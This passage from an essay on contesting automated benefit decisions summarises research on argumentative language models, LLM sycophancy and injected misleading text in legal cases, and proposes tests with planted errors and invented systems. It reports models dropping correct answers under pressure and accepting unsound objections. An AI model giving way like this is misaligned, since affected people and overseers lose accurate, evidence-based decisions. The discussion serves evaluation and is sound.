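A correction can be local, changing one decision, or global, changing a shared rule or argument and so affecting later cases. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced argumentative language models, which allow local correction. Given a claim, a language model writes one argument for it and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those. The model then gives the arguments base scores, and a program uses DF-QuAD to combine the scores into a final strength for the claim. The system labels the claim true if this strength exceeds 0.5.

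A user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument. In the paper's example, the system wrongly labels a claim false because the argument against it has a score of 0.9. A reader who notices faulty reasoning in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the label to true. The system was about as accurate as ordinary step-by-step prompting. With GPT-4o mini, it got 81% of one set of general claims right, compared with 79% for step-by-step prompting. With the larger GPT-4o, it got 83% of medical claims right, compared with 85%. These models are now old, and the researchers had not yet tested the system with people.

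Freedman and colleagues prove that adding an argument in favour of a claim, or raising the score of an existing one, never makes the claim weaker. A tenant needs more than this, because the decision may still not change. In the earlier example, the absence argument has an initial score of 0.8, and the benefit ends if the argument's final strength is 0.5 or above. If new evidence raises the strength of Ms A's exception from 0.30 to 0.36, the absence argument drops from 0.56 to 0.512 and her benefit still ends. Another scoring method guarantees some movement in the right direction, but not enough to change the decision.

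The edit affects only the current claim. For the next tenant who spends 12 days in a clinic, the model would write new arguments and could repeat the mistake.

### Correcting the shared arguments

ArgEval, the system that Dejl and colleagues tested on brain tumours, is designed to prevent this repetition. A language model reads the policy documents in advance, lists the possible decisions and builds a general graph of arguments for and against each one. Every argument below the top one has a condition, written in a formal notation, that determines when it applies. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain that controls a vital function such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of general fitness.

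The model extracts the relevant facts from each case's description. A program then removes every argument whose condition the case does not meet, along with any arguments that depend on it, and calculates the strength of what remains. A user who corrects an argument in the general graph therefore changes the result for every later case that meets its condition.

The researchers tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines and nine treatments. They made up 360 patients by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes. Using rules that a cancer specialist had reviewed, they labelled each treatment "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient, which gave 3,240 labels. They then measured the share of scores that fell in the right range for the label. The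 ranges overlap, so a score of 0.6 would match both "recommended" and "maybe recommended".

One baseline was a language model that read the guidelines and the patient's description and scored each treatment directly. The other was an adapted argumentative language model that built a new graph for every patient and treatment.

| | Labels matched, gpt-oss-20b | Labels matched, Qwen3-30B | Output in millions of tokens (pieces of text) |
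|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| New graph each time (four versions) | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval (eight versions) | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

ArgEval's best version did slightly better than either baseline, at a fraction of the cost, but its worst matched fewer than half the labels. Dejl and colleagues attribute this variation to the shared general graphs, where a fault affects every patient. An organisation that shares graphs so that corrections apply to every case has to accept this risk.

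### One correction and 360 patients

To show what a correction can do, the researchers took a middling version of ArgEval that matched 80.1% of the labels and examined its output for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The system correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable options, a longer course and surgery, above a suitable drug.

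For the longer course, the graph contained the right arguments about elderly patients, but the arguments about fit patients outweighed them. The researchers raised some scores and lowered others until the total fell just below 0.5. For surgery, the graph already contained the right conditions for advising against it, but the language model had failed to recognise that a tumour in the thalamus met them. The researchers therefore rewrote the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract.

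With both changes, the share of matching labels for all 360 patients rose to 87.8%, a net gain of about 250 labels. This was the best result with this language model, but it beat direct scoring by only about three labels.

The gain is probably larger than an office should expect from one correction. The patients differ in only five respects, and a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, so a mistake about the thalamus recurs 120 times. Real cases vary more. The researchers also chose the example and made the corrections themselves. The gain is a net figure, so it does not show how many labels became wrong.

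The description of the thalamus is also the better correction. It fixes a misplaced "counts as", and a doctor could defend it to the next patient. The new scores came from adjusting numbers until one patient's result looked right, so they have the same weakness as the adjusted weights in the absence case.

### Who may change the rule for everyone

Ms A's successful challenge contains several corrections, which differ in reach:

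| What she established | What the office corrects | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor referred her | The referral field in her file | Ms A |
| This clinic's programme is medical treatment | The classification of the programme | Other patients on the same programme |
| Each day of treatment drops out | The counting rule | Every tenant with some days of treatment |
| Nobody had asked her for a referral | The application form | Future tenants |

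The review official can correct the referral field alone. It is less clear that she should be able to rewrite the counting rule, because her decision would bind people who had no part in Ms A's appeal. Suppose that tenants away for more than 90 days also get a lower service charge, and that the software uses the same count for both purposes. The new counting rule would take the discount from a tenant who spent 12 of her 97 days away in hospital.

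Dignum and colleagues connect local changes with appeals and global ones with audits by authorised third parties. This protects the shared rule from a hasty official, but if nothing else can trigger a global change, the mistake that Ms A found will continue until the next audit. It would be better to send every upheld appeal about the reading of a rule to a named person responsible for that rule. Within a fixed time, she must adopt the reading or record why she has not. Before adopting it, she runs the new version on old files and checks every result that changes, which would reveal the discount.

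Meanwhile, the office should hold back any decision that depends on the disputed reading. Otherwise Ms A keeps her benefit while another tenant with the same 97 days and the same 12 in a clinic loses hers, only because that tenant did not write in. If the person responsible rejects the new reading, Ms A has won on a ground that the office denies to everyone else. Quietly treating her as a special case would only hide this inconsistency, so the office then needs a ruling from a court or from the council that made the rule.

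When a dispute is about what the regulation means, the correction should apply to other cases too, because "the absence" can't mean single days for Ms A and the whole period for her neighbour. Some officials will prefer to correct only the individual decision, because each case has its own facts. That is a good reason for caution when the dispute is about classification, since Mr C's clinic may offer treatment in one programme and massages in another.

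A change to ArgEval's graph affects later cases, as with most rule software. Tenants who lost their benefit under the old reading remain without it unless somebody looks for them. The office can search for those who were away for more than 90 days in total, but for 90 or fewer not counting days of treatment. If the old software never recorded days of treatment, that search will find nobody, and the office has to write to everyone whose benefit it stopped for absence.

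The law may limit how far back the office can correct decisions, and it may treat people who gained from a mistake differently from those who lost. Asking a tenant to return money she received and spent in good faith is much harsher than paying another tenant what she was owed.

### Refusing to change and giving way too easily

Suppose an office passes challenges to the language model that made the decision. The simplest failure is that the model repeats its first answer, perhaps because the referral letter never reached the fields it reads. The opposite failure is that the model apologises and changes the decision, as it would for anyone who complained. This is harder to notice because the tenant is pleased.

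In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions with known answers, measuring separately how often the models gave way without evidence and how often they responded to it. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers on average. When the user supplied a reference note, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion ("I think …"), they corrected only 40% to 56%. An official should therefore enter Ms A's referral as a document from her doctor, instead of summarising it as something the tenant believes.

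Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. After such training, one of the models yielded to pressure 33 percentage points less often on fact-checking questions, but it also corrected itself in response to evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence helped, but not on every set of questions.

These models are much weaker than the best ones, but the problem has not disappeared. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, by replaying conversations with and without a line of disagreement. On moral questions, a user's opposing opinion changed a model's answer about 40 percentage points more often, on average, if the model had been inconsistent to begin with, although Opus 5 hardly changed its answers. A model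 may well be inconsistent about whether a clinic stay is medical treatment.

Most of the models that gave way to a stated opinion did not give way to a plain challenge. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points under an opinion and by 5 under a mild challenge. On arithmetic, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. As Huang and Zhang point out, a single "flip rate" counts both as the same behaviour, so a supplier who quotes that rate has not shown that its model responds to good arguments.

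Researchers disagree about whether simply telling a model "that's wrong" improves its answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges damage correct answers and that neither the challenges nor repeated questions repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that a challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if it can reason before answering. An office that uses a model at this stage should therefore at least let it reason first.

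How the office presents the challenge also affects whether the model accepts it. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models accepted a counterargument more often when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they compared both arguments side by side. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to give way, even when its conclusion was wrong, and so did a casual tone. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, but the office can easily take the precaution of giving a fresh copy of the model both arguments about the clinic without indicating which one the model wrote.

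Two letters with the same evidence should get the same result, even if one is better written. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe a tension in the judge's role, since a judge must be open to persuasion without simply following the better advocate. To study it, they gave models 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed, and varied the quality of the arguments on each side. Tenants who have a language model write their objections will make the problem more common.

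The best protection is to give the model less to decide. An official should rule on the disputed steps, and the software should not save a new result unless somebody has identified which fact, classification or interpretation changed. An entry saying only that the tenant disagreed would not be enough.

### A reviewer who cannot alter the result

An official may agree with Ms A and still be unable to help her. The official's screen may allow comments but not changes to the classification, or the official's finding may go back only as advice to the department that made the decision. Even if the official has the authority to correct the decision, the payment system may keep using last month's list.

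Before the office promises a review, it should check that the reviewer can change each numbered point in the letter, that a change triggers a new calculation, and that the new result reaches the payment system. The reviewer also needs time. If she has four minutes per file and must write a page to overturn a decision but only tick a box to confirm it, most decisions will stand, however good the objections are.

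## Testing whether a correct challenge succeeds

An office can lose a sound objection between the post room and the payment system even if its review official has all the powers she needs. A tester can check for this by submitting objections whose correct answers she already knows and following each one through to the final outcome.

### Planting errors

Lawyers first choose cases in which they agree that the tenant is entitled to the benefit. The tester then plants one error in each case, so that the system wrongly ends the benefit and writes its usual letter. In a rule-based system, she can alter an entry in the file or a line of the formal rule. It is harder to make a language model produce a particular mistake, so she might give it an outdated regulation or collect cases that it has already got wrong.

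She then sends two objections, each to a fresh copy of the case. The sound objection challenges the planted error, and the unsound one gives a bad reason for changing the result.

| Planted error | Sound objection | Unsound objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact: someone entered 79 days as 97 | "I was away for 79 days, as my tickets show." | "I phoned my neighbour every day, so I was not really absent." |
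| Wrong classification: a hospital stay counted as ordinary absence | "It was medical treatment. Here is the discharge letter." | "My beach holiday was medical treatment because it did me good." |
| Missed exception: the software never deducts days of treatment | "Your own file lists 12 days of treatment." | "I had 30 days of treatment the year before, so deduct those." |
| Missed exclusion: nobody checked the home | "My flat was flooded. Here is the surveyor's report." | "My flat was uninhabitable because the kitchen is ugly." |
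| Repealed rule: the software still uses an old 60-day limit | "The council repealed that limit before I left." | "The limit does not bind me because nobody told me about it." |
| Wrong priority: the absence rule prevailed over the statute protecting families | "The statute has the higher authority." | "The family rule prevails because it is older." |

Every tenant in the test is entitled to the benefit, so an unsound objection that succeeds produces the right result by accident. It still counts against the system, because the same objection could have worked for a tenant who wasn't entitled. If the reviewer rejects the unsound objection but notices the planted error herself, the tester should record this separately as good reviewing.

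The two objections in a pair should be similar in length, tone and number of enclosures, or the test may measure presentation. Reviewers should not know which letters are tests. A result counts as changed only when the next payment would change.

The test has three measures:

- **Visibility** is the share of planted errors that a reader can locate from the justification. The reader has the regulation and the tenant's true facts, but not the list of planted errors.
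- **Correction** is the share of sound objections that change the result.
- **False concession** is the share of unsound objections that change the result.

Each planted error must be the only reason the tenant is refused her benefit. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates explanations of denied requests, points out that if a refusal has several independent reasons, fixing only the one cited does not change the outcome. The explanations failed even though the rule systems behind them could be fully inspected. American credit rules advise lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so someone refused on five independent grounds could disprove all four in the letter and still get no loan. A tester should therefore run a separate group of cases with two grounds each. In these cases, disproving one ground should not change the result, and the letter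 should name both.

The tester can't score Ms A's dispute over "the absence", because competent lawyers might disagree about the answer. In disputes like this, the tester can only check whether the office answered the argument it received.

### Sixty cases and two systems

Suppose that two invented systems, P and Q, go through the test with ten cases of each kind:

| Planted error | P: visible | P: sound objections that succeed | P: unsound objections that succeed | Q: visible | Q: sound objections that succeed | Q: unsound objections that succeed |
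|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong classification | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Missed exception | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Missed exclusion | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Repealed rule | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong priority | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Total of 60 | 54 (90%) | 18 (30%) | 2 (3%) | 24 (40%) | 57 (95%) | 51 (85%) |

System P's letters are excellent and would impress a buyer, but 70% of sound objections fail. Half of the successful objections concern wrong facts, and no objection about a repealed rule or a wrong priority succeeds. This is probably because reviewers can edit the file but not the rules, which the supplier should be able to confirm in an afternoon.

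System Q accepts 85% of unsound objections, so a sound argument adds only ten percentage points to a tenant's chance of success. A buyer who counts only sound objections would miss this, and Q would look far better. The tenants who keep their benefit under Q are those who object, whether or not they are right. Those who trust the letter lose their benefit, and the letter shows fewer than half of the errors.

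Ten cases of each kind are enough to reveal a serious fault but too few to measure a correction rate. A system that corrects a quarter of errors about repealed rules would score 0 out of 10 about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The buyer should run more cases of any kind whose score would decide the purchase.

If a successful objection changes a shared rule, the tester should also rerun all the other cases and count those that become right separately from those that become wrong. A net gain like the one Dejl and colleagues reported can hide new errors.

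### Changing the case instead of the argument

A related test alters the facts of a case and checks whether the decision changes only when it should. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, call this relevance-sensitive evaluation. They built 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases, an original and an altered version, and recorded which statutes apply to each. Some alterations matter legally, such as adding that the offender gave himself up, while others only reword the facts. In a separate test, they added misleading text to longer cases, such as an invented authority or a command to reach a certain verdict.

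If *f*(*x*) is the system's answer to case *x*, and τ(*x*) is the altered case, the two requirements are:

- *f*(τ(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) if the alteration is legally irrelevant
- *f*(τ(*x*)) = *y*τ if it is relevant, where *y*τ is the right answer to the altered case

For the housing office, cutting Ms A's clinic stay from 12 days to three is a relevant change if each day of treatment is excluded from her count individually, because the count rises from 85 to 94. Changing her name or adding a sentence about a nonexistent court ruling is irrelevant.

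The researchers tested GPT-5.2 with three kinds of prompt, along with their own system, LexGuard, which is built on the same model. Like L4M, LexGuard has language models argue for the prosecution and the defence while a solver checks which statutes apply.

| | LexGuard | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, told how to reason | GPT-5.2, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right statutes after a relevant change | 77.0% | 69.1% | 70.8% | 73.6% |
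| Same answer after misleading text | 26.0% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers that became wrong after misleading text | 49.9% | 56.3% | 54.2% | 53.6% |

LexGuard did best on every row, but it kept its answer in only about a quarter of the cases with misleading text. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first row and leave out the second. The solver's formal rules cannot refer to irrelevant attributes such as a defendant's ethnicity, so changing only these attributes in the facts does not change the result. However, a language model extracts the facts from the text, and misleading sentences can probably influence the extraction.

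These figures are less precise than they look. Each answer is a list of statutes, so adding or dropping a single statute counts as a change. The paper's breakdown by type of misleading text also implies that LexGuard had only two to four fully correct answers that could become wrong in each group, so the last row is weak evidence. The breakdown of the other test covers at most 296 of the 8,000 pairs. GPT-5.2 is also well behind current models.

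Chen and colleagues define one of their measures in two different ways. One formula counts any change of answer after a relevant alteration as a success, so a system that switched to a random wrong statute would get a perfect score. The other definition compares the new answer with the correct one, which makes it the better test for anyone copying the method.

Running LexGuard cost about 8 cents a case. At that price, the computing for 60 original decisions and 120 objections would cost about $15, which is too little to justify leaving out the software part of the test. Preparing the cases and having officials review the objections would cost much more. An office needs both kinds of test, because a system could respond correctly to every altered fact and still have no way to take in a tenant's letter.

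### Whether people can use the chance to object

The planted-error test uses objections written by a specialist. Ms A would have to notice the error herself, decide that objecting is worth the trouble and find the right words.

Early discussion of contestability paid little attention to these steps. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 of the public responses to the Australian government's 2019 proposal to make contestability one of eight ethical principles for AI. The respondents disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability. Most wanted the kinds of review that already exist for human decisions. They wrote little about what an explanation should contain, and none described in detail how a person would lodge a challenge. Most of the responses came from companies and academics, so they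 are a poor guide to what people like Ms A would want.

For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 European experts on AI regulation about a model that France's family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households, and the agency flags about 100,000 of them a year for investigation. The experts distinguished explanation from justification, and individual challenges from collective ones, such as class actions.

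One expert, asked to advise an invented claimant whom the model had flagged, said she "doesn't stand a chance" because the model's indicators counted against people like her and she could hardly change them. Other experts noted that a single decision can follow every rule even when the pattern across many decisions shows that the policy is at fault. The planted-error test would miss such a fault because it takes the rules as given, so a system could score 100% on correction and still send most of its investigators to poor households.

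In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations raised people's ratings of how fairly the process informed them, while the chance to contest raised their ratings of how fair the procedure was. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. This suggests that a better explanation doesn't make up for the lack of an appeal.

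The content of the reasons also affects how fair a decision seems. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany three invented official decisions, about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants got no reasons, some read only that the decision followed "the applicable regulations", some read the abstract rule, and some read both the rule and how it applied to the person's case. Reasons about the individual case made the decision seem fairer than the abstract rule alone, and they had a larger effect when a machine had decided.

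But perceived fairness is a poor substitute for the correction rate. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer and others found that getting a favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people thought an AI system's decision was fair. System Q would score very well on perceived fairness, because almost everyone who complains to it wins. Individual reasons might also make a wrong decision seem fair, so a well-written letter could discourage people from objecting without correcting any errors.

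More recent work has studied the people who help others object. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. Explanations could help them find grounds for a challenge, but human intervention remained crucial.

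None of these studies measured how often people with a correct objection found it and won. An office could measure this by giving volunteers letters with planted errors. Half would get the one-sentence letter that Ms A first received, and half the better letter with numbered points. All would have the same facts and the same way to object. The office would count how many volunteers challenged the planted error and how many of those got the result changed. If more volunteers challenged the error with the better letter but no more of them got the result changed, the fault would lie in the review.

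### Why appeal figures are ambiguous

Offices often have figures on real appeals already, and it is tempting to use them instead of running a test. Suppose that two invented offices report that 2% of tenants appealed and that 70% of the appeals succeeded:

| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to stop a benefit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 20 | 20 |
| Successful appeals | 14 | 14 |
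| Wrong decisions in total | 14 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions that nobody appealed | 0 | 186 |

The published figures are identical, but Office 1 corrected all of its errors and Office 2 corrected 7%. An auditor can tell the offices apart by checking a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. In a sample of 100, she would find no errors at Office 1 and about 19 at Office 2.

People have many reasons not to appeal a wrong decision. Lyons and colleagues mention cost, time and ignorance of legal rights as barriers to going to court. They also cite a survey of 519 social media users. Of the 230 who had appealed against a platform's decision, many had trouble, often because the platform gave no instructions or never replied. Distrust may also discourage appeals. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in 21 interviews that people's views of a decision-maker's ability, benevolence and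 integrity depended partly on who the decision-maker was.

A rising appeal rate can therefore be a good sign. *Contestability on the Margins* recommends that systems ask applicants whether they want to be connected to someone who can help, instead of only printing contact details. An office that did this would probably receive more appeals even if its decisions were no worse. One expert in *Two Means to an End Goal* predicted that an agency that explained its decisions properly would be flooded with challenges. A manager with a target of keeping the appeal rate low has a reason to keep decision letters vague.

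The share of appeals that succeed is just as hard to interpret. A high share may mean that the first decisions were careless, that only people with strong cases appealed, that tenants sent in new evidence, or that the reviewers grant appeals regardless of merit. A low share may mean that the decisions were good or that the reviewers couldn't change them.

The law can also distort success rates. In Stewart's collection of legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, challengers with full access to the evidence won 45 of 51 resolved cases, while those with only partial access won 56 of 58. All six losses with full access were cases against online platforms, which a US statute, Section 230, shields from liability, so the lower win rate doesn't show that more evidence hurts. Unresolved cases add to the distortion, because 17 of the 28 disputes without access to evidence were still open, compared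 with 31 of the other 140. The sample may also miss administrative appeals, the kind Ms A would bring.

An office that publishes appeal figures should therefore break them down by the step people challenged and the reason for each change, such as new evidence, a wrong classification or a wrong rule. Alongside them, it should publish the error rate from a random sample of unappealed decisions. If 60% of successful appeals depend on a document the office never asked for, it can correct its application form. If almost none concern a wrong rule, the figures can't show whether the rules are right or objections to them never succeed. The office can plant errors to test this.
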